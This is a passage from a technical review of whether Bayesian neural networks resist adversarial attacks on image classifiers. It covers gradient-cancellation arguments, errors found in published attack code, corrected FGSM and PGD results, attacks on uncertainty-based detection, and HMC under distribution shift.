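The five networks have an average w₂ of −0.24 instead of zero, so their averaged prediction falls as x₂ increases. An attacker who follows this slope flips the label just beyond x₂ = 6.

Adding networks postpones the flip but does not prevent it. At a large positive x₂, each network outputs a probability near 0 or 1, depending on the sign of its w₂, so the averaged probability approaches the share of networks with positive w₂. With an odd number of networks, this share cannot be exactly one half, so either a large increase or a large decrease in x₂ leads to the wrong label. For 101 networks, the share typically differs from one half by about 0.04, and the flip occurs at around x₂ = 20.

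An image has many such directions. The exact posterior average has no slope in any of them, but the small slopes left after averaging a finite number of networks add up. Suppose 600 features are always zero in training, each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, and the attacker may change each feature by 0.3. After averaging n networks, the mean weight on a feature typically has a size of about 0.08/√n. Moving every feature in its worst direction lowers the mean score by about 600 × 0.3 × 0.08/√n, or 14.4/√n. This would reverse a score of 2 with 10 networks, where the drop is 4.6, but not with 100, where it is 1.4. About 50 networks are needed to prevent the reversal.

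A small gradient is therefore not enough to protect a network. Both papers point out that the fast gradient sign method can succeed even when the gradient is tiny, if the signs of its components are still meaningful.

### Single networks

In the table, the network with weight decay is the most stable of the three. The training data do not counteract the penalty on w₂, so training shrinks w₂ to zero and the network ignores x₂. Izmailov and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the most probable setting of the weights under a Gaussian prior. Whether 0.98 or 0.58 is the better answer at x₂ = 10 depends on whether x₂ affects the true label, and we cannot learn that from the training data. If x₂ is a corner pixel that an attacker has brightened, the single network gives the better answer by ignoring it.

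Without weight decay, a single network does much worse because gradient descent never changes w₂ from its random starting value. If that value were −0.7, the probability of class 1 would already be 0.46 at x₂ = 3.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extend this to networks with m hidden units and d inputs whose training data leave ℓ directions unused. They train only the first layer and use standard random starting weights with variance 1/d. If k units are active at an input, the gradient in the unused directions almost certainly has a length of at least

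√(kℓ / 2md)

With half the units active, 784 inputs and 631 unused directions, this slope is 0.45. If the slope stayed the same, a score of 2 would fall to zero within a distance of 4.5. A large gradient does not by itself guarantee an adversarial example, so they also prove that, for networks with far fewer hidden units than unused directions, moving any input in the subspace along the same direction can flip its label, though the required distance varies between inputs.

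Weight decay of strength λ shrinks the leftover weights by a factor of (1 − ηλ) at each training step of size η. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, they fall to 37 per cent of their starting values after 10,000 steps and to 0.7 per cent after 50,000, so a network that trains briefly can keep much of the weakness. Smaller starting weights also reduce the weakness.

### Does the network have to be infinitely wide?

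When the data lie in a linear subspace, the gradients cancel even without infinite width, which looks like the least realistic assumption. At a point with x₂ = 0, a network's slope in x₂ is a sum over the hidden units, where each term is the unit's weight on x₂ times a factor that depends only on the other weights. If x₂ is zero throughout the data, then by the lemma of Izmailov and colleagues, the posterior for the weights on x₂ is the same as their prior, which is symmetric about zero and independent of everything else. The slope therefore averages to exactly zero over the posterior at any width. The same holds for any linear subspace if all first-layer weights have the same Gaussian prior, since rotating the inputs turns the unused directions into features that are always zero.

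This affects how to read a measurement by Bortolussi and colleagues. They trained networks with one hidden layer on points along the line x₁ = x₂ and measured the average slope at right angles to it. With HMC and a noise level of 0.4, the slope was 0.056 for 16 hidden units, 0.061 for 64 and 0.013 for 512. Ordinary training gave 0.434, 0.261 and 0.123. They interpret the decrease for HMC as convergence to the infinite limit. However, if the prior treats the two inputs alike, the exact average slope is zero at all three widths, so the measured HMC slopes come from finitely many samples or from imperfect sampling.

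### Flat and curved data

The assumption of a linear subspace is harder to defend. Melamed and colleagues support it with principal component analysis, which finds the flat subspace that captures the most variance. In MNIST, 153 of the 784 dimensions hold 95 per cent of the variance, and in CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 do.

The missing 5 per cent of the variance matters at the scale of an attack. The colour values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a typical image lies roughly √(0.05 × 3,072 × 0.25²), or 3.1, from the 216-dimensional subspace. An attack that changes every value by 8/255 moves an image by only 1.7. A typical image therefore already lies further from the subspace than the attack can move it, and the posterior weights in the directions outside the subspace are not simply draws from the prior.

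The subspace also has to pass through the origin. Suppose that x₂ is always 1 instead of 0, and that the data fix the score b + w₂ at 2, where b is a bias. With the same standard normal prior on b and w₂, each has a posterior mean of 1, so the mean score is 1 + x₂, which has a slope of 1 at the training data. At x₂ = −2, the exact posterior average gives class 1 a probability of only 0.33, so the label flips. Weight decay does not help, because it also sets both values to 1. This can happen in practice because many programs subtract the same average brightness from every pixel, which turns an always-black pixel from 0 into a constant negative number. Subtracting each pixel's own average avoids the problem.

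For curved manifolds, Bortolussi and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately, because many kernels give weight only to nearby training points and a smooth surface is almost flat over a short distance. The approximation gets worse as more distant training points gain influence. Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1 and the kernel depends on distance. A training point 0.3 radians from the input under attack contributes a slope off the circle that is 15 per cent of its slope along the circle. At 1.5 radians, it is 93 per cent. The argument is therefore reasonable for a squared-exponential kernel with a short length scale, but weaker for the ReLU kernel, whose covariance does not fade with distance. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem for single networks too.

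### A zero gradient and a finite step

A zero gradient describes the prediction only very close to a point, but an attacker takes a step of finite size. In the two-feature example, the averaged probability peaks at x₂ = 0, where its slope is zero. At x₂ = 1 its slope is −0.10, which is steeper than the slope of any of the five networks at x₂ = 0. An attack that begins with a small random move would immediately find a direction that lowers the probability.

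Whether the label can flip depends on the kernel:

- With a dot-product kernel, a step of any length t in direction v changes nothing, because (x + tv)·xᵢ = x·xᵢ for every training input. The posterior mean stays exactly the same.
- With a squared-exponential kernel, the step multiplies every kernel value by exp(−t²/2l²). The mean shrinks towards zero but keeps its sign.
- With the ReLU kernel, the mean can change sign. Take one training point at (0, 0) with label +1 and another at (4, 0) with label −1, with the prior variances set to 1 and a noise variance of 0.02. The mean at (0, 0) is 0.97 and its slope in x₂ is exactly zero. At (0, 4) it has fallen to 0.74, and at (0, 20) it is −0.13.

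The flip in the last case happens at about x₂ = 17.5, more than four times the distance between the two training points, which is too far to count as an adversarial example. But it shows that the theorem alone cannot rule out a flip. A proof of robustness would also have to bound how fast the gradient grows as one moves away from the data.

If a change within the attacker's limit could flip the prediction without the gradient revealing it, that would be gradient masking, not robustness. Bortolussi and colleagues state that their results guarantee protection only against gradient-based attacks. Carbone and colleagues found that random changes did more damage than gradient-based ones in three of four comparisons, as one would expect if the gradients revealed little about where the errors were.

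### Attacks along the manifold

The theorem does not cover changes that keep the input on the data manifold M. For these changes, the argument depends on the network being right everywhere on M, which Carbone and colleagues justify by assuming unlimited data. With limited data, Bortolussi and colleagues accept that the gradient along M may not be zero. In their experiment on the line x₁ = x₂, the slope along the line averaged about 1.2 at every width, because the true function changes along the line.

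A network can also be very accurate without being right everywhere, like the one that Gilmer and colleagues trained on two spheres. Removing its slopes in directions off the manifold would not correct its errors on the spheres. An experiment by Melamed and colleagues with ordinary networks supports this. They projected MNIST onto a 32-dimensional subspace, trained networks with smaller and smaller starting weights in the first layer, and measured how far an attack had to move an input to change its predicted label. The required distance grew for attacks outside the subspace but hardly changed for attacks within it.

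### Which gradient the attacker averages

In both papers, the attacker averages the gradients of each network's loss, while the damage is measured on the averaged prediction. The theorem is about a third quantity, the average gradient of the networks' outputs. By the chain rule, the gradient of one network's loss is ℓ′(f)∇f, where ℓ′(f) is the rate at which the loss changes with the output f and differs between networks.

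For example, suppose two networks score the right class at 2 and 0.5, and these scores have slopes of +1 and −1 in some direction. The average score then has a slope of zero. The logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), has derivatives of −0.12 and −0.38 with respect to the two scores, so the average loss has a slope of 0.13. The averaged probability of the right class has a slope of −0.065. An attacker could use either of these slopes, even though the output gradients cancel.

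Under the theorem's assumptions, the slope off the subspace is independent of the output at the same point. The slope and the factor multiplying it can therefore be averaged separately, and their product is zero because the slope averages to zero. The gradients of the average loss and of the averaged prediction are then both zero in directions off the subspace. This independence can fail on a curved manifold, or after the attack's first step has moved the input away from the data, and the two gradients may then point in different directions.

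### Other ways to average

Carbone and colleagues doubt that the exact posterior is the only distribution under which gradients cancel, but they rule out the bootstrap, which trains each network on a random resample of the data, because resampling varies the fit along the manifold but not off it. This is correct if all the networks start from the same weights. With different random starts and no weight decay, each network keeps its starting weights in the unused directions. These weights are distributed symmetrically about zero and are independent of everything that training changes, so their effects cancel on average as the ensemble grows.

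For data in a linear subspace, a deep ensemble trained without weight decay therefore has the same cancellation as the exact posterior. The cancellation comes from the random starting weights, not from approximating the posterior, so it would remain even if training sent the members to the wrong regions in the wrong proportions. With enough weight decay, every member is nearly flat in the unused directions, so there is almost no gradient to cancel.

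Bortolussi and colleagues say that the protection from variational inference depends on the quality of the approximation and is not guaranteed in general. In their image experiments, the average gradient shrank faster with HMC than with variational inference as they added samples. But a poorer approximation can also increase robustness, as a linear model shows. If x₁ = x₂ in all the training data, the data determine the sum w₁ + w₂ but leave the difference w₁ − w₂ with its prior variance of 2. If the data are informative enough that a mean-field approximation gives each weight a variance of 0.01, it gives the difference a variance of only 0.02. The output of nearly every sampled network then changes little when an input moves perpendicular to the line x₁ = x₂, and a handful of these networks would resist an attack that succeeds against the same number of exact posterior samples.

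## Attacks on sampled and approximate posteriors

Both arguments for robustness depend on conditions that real networks only partly meet, so experiments are needed to show how much protection remains. From 2018 onwards, researchers who attacked Bayesian networks often reported substantial robustness. Feng and colleagues then found errors in the code behind several of these results. After they corrected the attacks, sampled and approximate posteriors kept the right label no more often than ordinary networks did. HMC was better at detecting attacked images, but the reason is still unclear.

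### High robust accuracy on digits and clothing

Carbone and colleagues trained Bayesian networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST with HMC and with mean-field variational inference. They attacked the networks by following the loss gradient averaged over the sampled networks. For MNIST, Feng and colleagues list the reported robust accuracy of HMC as 96 per cent under the one-step FGSM attack and 97 per cent under the multi-step PGD attack. The variational networks had a robust accuracy of about 94 per cent under both.

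The HMC figures look suspicious even without looking at the code. They show PGD doing less damage than FGSM, when it should do more. They also show the network scoring higher under attack than the 95.9 per cent that Feng and colleagues measured on clean digits when they re-evaluated it, which should not happen.

Carbone and colleagues also attacked an ordinary network and a deep ensemble of 100 networks. On 1,000 MNIST digits, PGD cut the single network's accuracy from 97.7 to 1.5 per cent and the ensemble's from 99.4 to 0.3 per cent, while a variational network's fell only from 96.1 to 89.8 per cent. They took this as a sign that averaging networks trained from different random starts is not enough for robustness. If they are right, approximating the posterior would add robustness that an ensemble lacks.

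Bortolussi and colleagues later tested networks with one hidden layer of 512 units. They let the attacks change each pixel by up to 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on FashionMNIST, and averaged the gradients of 50 posterior samples. The table gives the clean accuracy and the share of test images on which each attack failed, in per cent.

| Data and training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
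| MNIST, ordinary training | 98.4 | 37.6 | 33.4 |
| MNIST, variational | 97.4 | 62.3 | 50.8 |
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4 | 87.6 | 86.4 |
| FashionMNIST, ordinary training | 89.1 | 51.0 | 41.0 |
| FashionMNIST, variational | 86.2 | 62.2 | 58.1 |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 82.8 | 66.1 | 63.9 |

One would expect this ranking if robustness came from the posterior and better approximations preserved more of that robustness. But the HMC network was seven points less accurate than the ordinary one on clean digits, and a network that fits the data less closely can be smoother and harder to attack for that reason alone. Feng and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Blaas and Roberts in which narrow priors made variational networks more robust but prevented them from fitting the data.

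Bortolussi and colleagues have evidence against this explanation. They trained more than 1,000 Bayesian networks with different settings and found that more accurate HMC networks were also more robust under FGSM, whereas ordinary networks showed the opposite trend. For variational networks on MNIST, robustness also seemed to fall as accuracy rose. They chose a different attack strength for each training method based on its average robustness, so the results show trends within a method but can't be used to compare methods.

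### Sampled networks and their distilled copies

Vadera, Shukla and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Adversarial Robustness of Monte Carlo and Distillation Methods*, studied whether a single network trained to imitate many keeps their robustness. They sampled small convolutional networks with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, running a million iterations and keeping every hundredth network after a burn-in. During sampling, they trained a student network to reproduce the samples' predictions on training images with a little added noise.

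On MNIST and CIFAR-10, FGSM and PGD succeeded much less often against the averaged samples than against an ordinary network, and their success rates fell further as the number of samples grew. The distilled student was only marginally more robust than the ordinary network. Adding more noise during distillation made the student slightly more robust but less accurate on clean images. Vadera and colleagues conclude that distillation fails to capture the posterior predictive away from the training data.

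That would be a clear case of an approximation losing a property, if the two attacks had been equally strong. Against the sampled networks, the attack averaged the gradients of their separate losses, which Vadera and colleagues treat as the gradient of the ensemble's loss. For K networks that give the true label probabilities pᵢ with average p̄, the correct gradient is

∇(−log p̄) = (1/K) Σᵢ (pᵢ/p̄) ∇Lᵢ

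where Lᵢ is the loss of network i. The factor pᵢ/p̄ is missing from the plain average. It directs the attack towards networks that still give the right answer.

Suppose three networks with two classes and equally steep scores give the true label probabilities of 0.0001, 0.9 and 0.9. The size of each loss gradient is proportional to 1 − pᵢ, so in the plain average the first network, which is already wrong and needs no further change, counts ten times as much as either of the others. With the correct factors, each of the other two counts 900 times as much as the first.

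The student is a single network, so its gradient needs no such factors and the attack on it was at full strength. Part of the gap between the sampled networks and the student may therefore be due to the weaker attack on the sampled networks. Feng and colleagues did not re-examine this experiment, so how much is unknown.

### Attacks without gradients

If a network's gradients mislead the attacker, an attack that doesn't use them should do better. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2021) tested such attacks on networks trained with HMC, SWAG and three kinds of variational inference. Wicker and Laurenti had also co-written the paper that found HMC robust.

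Their most effective method was a genetic algorithm, which works in generations:

1. Draw a set of random changes within the allowed limit.
2. Add each change to the image and score it by how far it raises the loss of the Bayesian network's prediction.
3. Pick random pairs of changes and keep the better one of each pair.
4. Combine the survivors into new changes, alter some of them at random, and return to the scoring step.

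On MNIST, HMC networks kept about 95 per cent accuracy under PGD with changes of up to 0.1. The genetic algorithm fooled them on up to 40 per cent of the images that had withstood gradient-based attacks. On FashionMNIST, it improved on PGD by up to 30 per cent against HMC, but PGD was the best attack on the other methods. On MNIST, PGD reduced the accuracy of SWAG networks to about 10 per cent.

Yuan and colleagues also trained an ordinary network to copy the Bayesian network's predictions, attacked the copy with PGD, and used the resulting images against the original. On the MNIST networks sampled with HMC, this worked considerably better than attacking the original directly. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one who works from a copy, so this result indicates gradient masking, meaning that adversarial examples exist but the original's gradients don't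 lead the attack to them.

They read the results as support for the argument that gradients cancel, since gradient-based attacks worked better on cruder approximations. However, the comparison favored PGD's targets, because PGD took only five steps and followed averaged gradients, while the genetic algorithm scored each change on the averaged prediction. The genetic algorithm's advantage may come from having the right objective as well as from not using gradients.

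Bortolussi and colleagues also tried a gradient-free attack, zeroth-order optimisation (ZOO), which estimates the gradient from how small changes to the input affect the output. They again found Bayesian networks more robust than ordinary ones. But in tests by Yuan and colleagues, ZOO did no better than PGD against HMC on MNIST, so resistance to it adds little evidence of robustness.

### Dropout uncertainty as a detector

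Even when an attack makes a network predict the wrong label, the network's uncertainty might help detect the attack. In a 2018 paper on measures of uncertainty, separate from their work on idealised networks, Smith and Gal used Monte Carlo dropout to detect attacks on photographs of cats and dogs. According to Feng and colleagues, Smith and Gal reported that epistemic uncertainty in particular might separate attacked images from clean and noisy ones.

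The released code had two faults that made the detector look better than it was. First, the code left the network's normalisation layers in training mode, where they rescale each image using averages over its batch. The code processed clean, noisy and attacked images in separate batches, so those averages could reveal which group an image belonged to. Second, the code clipped the noisy images' pixel values at 1, although they ranged from 0 to 255, which made the images nearly identical. The network had very little epistemic uncertainty about them, so the detector accepted them and appeared good at recognising harmless noise.

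After correcting these faults, Feng and colleagues attacked the network with ten steps of PGD and changes of up to 10/255. Selective accuracy stayed flat as they rejected more images, so the detector did no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty. With 40 steps, selective accuracy fell instead, because the detector rejected clean images before attacked ones.

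Because the gradients became small during the longer attack, another attack first targeted the network with dropout switched off, then used 40 more steps to lower the dropout network's uncertainty from that starting point. This reduced accuracy to 2 per cent and also fooled the detector.

### Errors in the attack code

The code for Carbone and colleagues' MNIST and FashionMNIST results had three problems, including the averaging of separate gradients described above.

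Another mistake was applying the softmax twice. The softmax turns a network's scores into probabilities. Standard attack software takes scores as input and applies the softmax itself, but a Bayesian network has to average probabilities, so it has already applied the softmax once. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 into 0.23, and a probability of 0 into 0.085 if another class has all the probability. The loss can then rise only from 1.46 to 2.46, whereas the correct loss starts at 0 and has no upper limit. Feng and colleagues found this mistake in all the code they examined, including Smith and Gal's.

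The remaining problem was numerical and came from the trained networks' very large scores. If the leading score exceeds the others by 110, single-precision arithmetic rounds the other probabilities to exactly zero, and the gradient becomes zero too. FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign, which is then also zero, so the attack leaves the image unchanged and counts as a failure.

To avoid this, Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while computing the attack, which turns a gap of 110 into 1.1. They then tested the attacked images, with changes of up to 0.3, on the original network. The table gives robust accuracy on MNIST in per cent.

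| Training method and attack | Reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, FGSM | 96.0 | 11.6 |
| HMC, PGD | 97.0 | 2.2 |
| Variational, FGSM | 93.6 | 51.5 |
| Variational, PGD | 93.8 | 0.07 |

The correction also removes the variational networks' apparent advantage over deep ensembles. The ensemble of 100 networks kept 0.3 per cent accuracy under PGD, and the variational networks keep no more than that under a proper attack. Averaging still gives ensembles no robustness, and the comparison is no longer evidence that a variational posterior provides any.

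Zero gradients could also explain the link between accuracy and robustness, if the larger set of experiments had the same numerical problem. More accurate networks often have larger scores, which make the gradient more likely to round to zero. These networks would then look more robust to FGSM without being so. However, rounding is unlikely to explain all the small gradients, because Bortolussi and colleagues found markedly larger gradients in the individual sampled networks than in their average.

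A third group, Zhang and colleagues (2021), had proposed a training penalty to make Bayesian networks more robust. Their code followed the gradient of one randomly chosen network instead of that of the average prediction. It also used a PGD step thousands of times larger than the permitted change, so every step moved each pixel to one end of its range. With changes of up to 0.16, correcting the code reduced robust accuracy from 44 to 24 per cent under FGSM and from 11 to 4 per cent under PGD.

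### HMC and three surrogates under a corrected attack

Feng and colleagues then trained their own models, using HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, and variational inference in weight space and in function space. Most of the comparison used a four-layer convolutional network, about the largest they could sample with HMC. Their attacks used 40 PGD steps to increase the loss of the averaged prediction, with ten posterior samples per step, and they measured accuracy with 100 samples. Clean accuracy was about 99 per cent on MNIST and 92 to 93 per cent on FashionMNIST for every method. The table shows accuracy after the attacks, in per cent.

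| Method | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | FashionMNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 21.4 | 0.6 | 6.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10.2 | 0.5 | 5.4 |
| Weight-space variational | 2.6 | 0.6 | 5.5 |
| Function-space variational | 41.9 | 0.6 | 5.5 |
| Ordinary network | 37.2 | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Under PGD, the ordinary network did slightly better than all four Bayesian methods. On CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues used a larger network and left out HMC, the surrogates kept 4 to 5 per cent and the ordinary network 5 per cent. The team also reports no significant difference for smaller changes. A 2021 thesis by Blaas had also found no difference in robustness between HMC and an ordinary network on MNIST and FashionMNIST.

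Testing with FGSM alone would have made function-space variational inference look much more robust than the weight-space version, at 42 per cent against 3, but PGD breaks both completely.

These results refute the claim that a Bayesian network sampled in the usual way on small image tasks is inherently robust. They are weaker evidence about the exact posterior, because the HMC chains were very short. Feng and colleagues describe 20 steps of size 0.001 for each sample, a trajectory of length 0.02. Izmailov and colleagues used a length of 0.70 and took about 70,000 steps per sample. Over 100 samples, random moves of about 0.02 shift a weight that the data do not constrain by only about 0.02 × √100, or 0.2. Unless the prior is very narrow, such a weight stays near its starting value, and the chain does not sample both of its signs evenly.

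The gradients cancel only if the samples cover both signs evenly. A short chain that starts on one side of zero may stay there, so the average keeps a slope that an attacker can follow. The earlier favourable results had the same weakness, since Carbone and colleagues took only ten steps per sample. Longer chains might be more robust, though attacks along the data manifold would still be possible.

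### Attacking accuracy and uncertainty together

Feng and colleagues designed a two-stage attack called PGD+ to test whether the models could at least recognise attacked images. The first 40 steps raise the loss until the network gives a wrong label. The next 40 start from that image and lower the total entropy of the prediction, while keeping the image within the original limit. The attacker uses the network's own prediction as the label, so doesn't need the true one. In their trials, PGD+ did more damage than 80 steps against accuracy alone or 80 steps against a weighted sum of the two aims.

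They mixed clean and attacked images in equal numbers and computed average selective accuracy (ASA), for which random rejection scores 50. The last column of the table gives results for a different test, in which the network was trained on digits, half the images show clothing, and the attacker changes only the clothing images to make the network less uncertain about them.

| Method | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | FashionMNIST, PGD+ | Digits and attacked clothing |
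|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.2 | 60.2 | 41.3 | 47.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 24.6 | 27.3 | 28.9 | 20.0 |
| Weight-space variational | 35.3 | 20.3 | 24.9 | 18.0 |
| Function-space variational | 38.8 | 17.5 | 24.2 | 15.5 |

The surrogates failed badly under attack. They were less uncertain about attacked images than about clean ones, even when the attack aimed only at accuracy, as in Smith's experiment with dropout. In the clothing test, all four methods scored about 84 without an attack. With one, function-space variational inference scored 15.5, close to the lowest possible score, because it rejected nearly all the digits before any of the clothing.

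HMC's detection score of 60 on MNIST is above chance and more than twice that of any surrogate, contrary to Feng and colleagues' summary that every method fails and comes close to the minimum score. Failed attacks cannot account for this result, since HMC scored 63 under plain PGD, which left fewer than 1 per cent of attacked digits correctly classified. The network misclassified almost all of these images, but tended to be less sure about them than about clean ones.

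On FashionMNIST and in the clothing test, HMC scored below 50, so an attacker would defeat it there too, but it still scored well above the surrogates. The paper acknowledges in its discussion, but not in its abstract or summary of results, that the approximate methods were less robust than HMC at selective prediction.

### Why HMC's uncertainty held up better

HMC may have better uncertainty estimates. If its samples disagree more than a surrogate's, it is harder to find a small change that makes them all confident in the same wrong class. The log loss on accepted MNIST images under PGD+ supports this. It averaged 4.5 for HMC and 10.0 to 10.8 for the surrogates, so HMC's errors were much less confident. If this explanation is right, the surrogates lost a property of the posterior by approximating it badly, and better inference could restore part of that property.

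The attack may also have been too weak for HMC. Each step averages the gradients from ten sampled networks, and this average is noisier when the networks differ more. Suppose the gradients for one pixel have a mean of 0.1. The average of ten has the right sign 94 per cent of the time if their standard deviation is 0.2, as it might be for a surrogate whose samples are all alike, but only 62 per cent of the time if it is 1. The average of ten predictions also has lower entropy, on average, than the full average, so the attacker would underestimate the remaining uncertainty.

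Feng and colleagues found that they didn't need more than ten samples. Ten were clearly enough to make HMC predict the wrong label, which counts against the idea that noise protected it. But lowering the entropy can need a more precise attack than changing the label, because low entropy requires nearly all the networks to agree, while the label changes once another class has the highest average probability.

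A difference in training data also complicates the comparison. To save memory, Feng and colleagues trained HMC on only 10,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training images. A network trained on fewer images should generally be less certain, and HMC's log loss on clean images was 0.20, against 0.00 to 0.02 for the surrogates. Lower confidence on every image would not by itself help distinguish attacked images from clean ones, but the smaller training set might affect the two groups differently.

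Better uncertainty probably explains at least part of HMC's lead, because HMC was ahead in all three tests and the same ten samples had been enough to destroy its accuracy. Repeating PGD+ with all 100 samples at every step would help to settle how large that part is. If HMC's score fell towards 20, the original attack was too weak. If it stayed near 60, the uncertainty itself had withstood the attack.

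On CIFAR-10, function-space variational inference had an ASA of 20.1 under PGD+, against 19.9 for the weight-space version and 19.7 for dropout. These differences are too small to matter, and all three scores are near the minimum. The results therefore do not support Feng and colleagues' suggestion that function-space variational inference was the most robust surrogate for the larger network at selective prediction.

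### Whether anyone has answered the critique

The journal version by Bortolussi and colleagues is dated 2025, but the journal accepted the text in March 2024 and put it online that April. The article's attacks still follow the average of the separate gradients, and it still presents its experiments as evidence of robustness, so it does not answer the critique.

The critique does not cover all of that article either. The faulty code that Feng and colleagues print comes from the 2020 paper's repository, and they say they object to its experiments, not the theory. Bortolussi and colleagues released separate code for their later experiments, which allowed changes of only 0.1 on MNIST instead of 0.3. Nobody seems to have retested those networks with a corrected attack. The 86 per cent figure for HMC is therefore doubtful but not disproved. The averaged gradients make it an overestimate of unknown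 size, and Bayesian methods showed no advantage in the corrected tests on other networks at smaller limits.

Later work has built on the critique. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains variational networks to withstand attacks and uses PGD+ as one of its standard tests. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) attacks a variational network both to raise and to lower its uncertainty. The network was trained on MNIST digits, and without an attack its entropy separated them well from notMNIST images, which fall outside its training classes.

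One attack raised the entropy of the digits, so that a system relying on the network would reject inputs it could have handled. The other lowered the entropy of the notMNIST images. This was harder, but an attack of strength 0.5 almost erased the difference in entropy between the two sets. These attacks were again on a surrogate, so the results don't show how a well-sampled posterior would respond.

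### Ensembles under attack

A deep ensemble is vulnerable for a reason that has little to do with Bayesian inference. Its members learn from the same data, so the changes that fool them partly coincide. Suppose the score gradients of K members all have length g, and the cosine of the angle between any two is ρ. Their average then has length

g √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

If the gradients were at right angles (ρ = 0), the average over 100 members would be a tenth as long as a single gradient, and an attacker would need a change about ten times as large. With ρ = 0.25, the average is still about half as long, and adding more members hardly reduces it. Doubling the change an attacker needs gives little protection when the allowed change was already several times larger than necessary.

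One response is to train the members to differ, which lowers ρ. This can defeat a standard attack without removing the adversarial examples. An attacker who knows about the defence can still find them by changing the loss, taking more steps or starting from several points. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break thirteen published defences, including an ensemble trained to make diverse predictions.

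Attacks can target a deep ensemble's uncertainty as well as its predicted labels. Feng and colleagues cite 2022 work by Zeng and colleagues, whose attack on this uncertainty stopped deep ensembles from detecting unfamiliar inputs. Feng and colleagues did not test deep ensembles themselves, so they report no ensemble score under PGD+ to compare with HMC's 60.

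## Exact posteriors under distribution shift

In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues found that HMC outperformed an ordinary network on familiar images but not on corrupted photographs. This was surprising because several approximate Bayesian methods had done better than ordinary training on shifted data, and models that are more accurate on familiar images are usually more accurate on shifted ones too. Changes such as fog, sensor noise and a new camera are also not chosen to exploit a network's weak points, so averaging over the posterior might protect against them even if it fails against a deliberate attack.

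### HMC on corrupted photographs

They used CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the CIFAR-10 test set with noise, blur, fog, pixelation and other corruptions at five intensities. The corruptions don't change the correct labels, so this is covariate shift. They compared the average of 720 posterior samples with an ordinary network of the same architecture, trained on the same images, also without data augmentation.

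On clean images, HMC was 89.6 per cent accurate and the ordinary network 83.4. Averaged over 16 corruptions and all intensities, they were about equally accurate, with HMC at 70.9 per cent and the ordinary network at 71.0, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. The ordinary network did better at high intensities. On the most strongly pixelated images, for example, it was 69 per cent accurate and HMC 44.

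HMC did better at detecting semantic shift. Izmailov and colleagues used the model's confidence to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from those in CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs in other classes, and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. HMC had an AUROC of 0.857 on CIFAR-100 and 0.881 on SVHN, slightly above a deep ensemble on both. Two methods designed for detection did about as well or better on CIFAR-100 (0.858 and 0.882) and much better on SVHN (0.967 and 0.991).

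### Digits, noise and a temperature of 0.001

Izmailov and colleagues reproduced the weakness on a small network with two hidden layers of 256 units. They trained it on clean MNIST digits and added Gaussian noise to the test images. HMC and ordinary training were almost equally accurate without noise, but HMC's accuracy fell much faster as the noise increased. At a noise level of 3, the ordinary network classified nearly 60 per cent of the digits correctly, compared with about 20 per cent for a single HMC sample.

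They suggest that most of the posterior's mass lies at settings that fit the training data less well than an optimised network does, so each sample is a weaker classifier. Averaging their predictions more than makes up for this on clean images, but not on noisy ones. Lowering the temperature to 0.001, which concentrates the samples on better-fitting settings, closed the gap, but changing the scale of the prior at temperature 1 did not.

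In a companion paper of the same year, Izmailov and colleagues tested more kinds of distribution shift. The table gives percentage accuracy for a fully connected MNIST network of the same size. The ordinary network uses weight decay.

| Test images | Ordinary network | HMC |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6 | 43.2 |
| Motion blur | 86.7 | 82.1 |
| Changed scale | 77.6 | 69.5 |
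| Brightness | 50.6 | 22.3 |
| Stripe | 34.1 | 34.8 |
| Edges only | 68.0 | 63.3 |

HMC's accuracy fell most under added noise and changes in brightness. A convolutional network fitted to MNIST with HMC was also almost 20 points less accurate on SVHN than one trained in the ordinary way. But after training on CIFAR-10, HMC was more accurate than the ordinary network on STL-10, another set of natural photographs with nine of the same classes.

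A shortage of samples cannot explain these results, because increasing the number from 100 to 1,200 raised accuracy on brightened digits only from 22.3 to 23.4 per cent. However, a chain that missed part of the posterior could still give a stable but wrong answer, and the chains in the larger CIFAR-10 experiment disagreed more on corrupted images than on clean ones.

In the companion paper, cooling the posterior to a temperature of 0.01 improved accuracy mainly on some noisy images and reduced it on the brightness and stripe corruptions. Average accuracy changed little.

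### Weights that the data leave at the prior

The companion paper attributes much of the damage to weights that the training data do not constrain. As in the earlier two-feature example, the weights on a feature that is always zero in training keep their prior distribution. MNIST has many such features because the pixels near the border are always black.

Suppose that one pixel always equals the average of its two neighbours in the training data, so x₁/2 + x₂/2 − x₃ = 0. The matching combination of the weights on those pixels, w₁/2 + w₂/2 − w₃, then has no effect on any training prediction. If the weights have independent Gaussian priors with equal variance, this combination keeps its prior distribution in the posterior. In an ordinary network, weight decay shrinks it to zero. When a corruption breaks the pattern, each network sampled from the posterior multiplies the deviation by a random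 number, while the ordinary network multiplies it by zero. The same is true of any other linear combination of features that never varies in training.

The prior on each weight of the MNIST network had a standard deviation of 0.1, and 631 of the 784 directions in the data hold only 5 per cent of the variance. If the weights in those directions stay at the prior, then by a rough calculation, image noise with a standard deviation of 3 adds noise to each hidden unit's input with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 3 × √631, or about 7.5. With weight decay, noise in those directions adds almost nothing.

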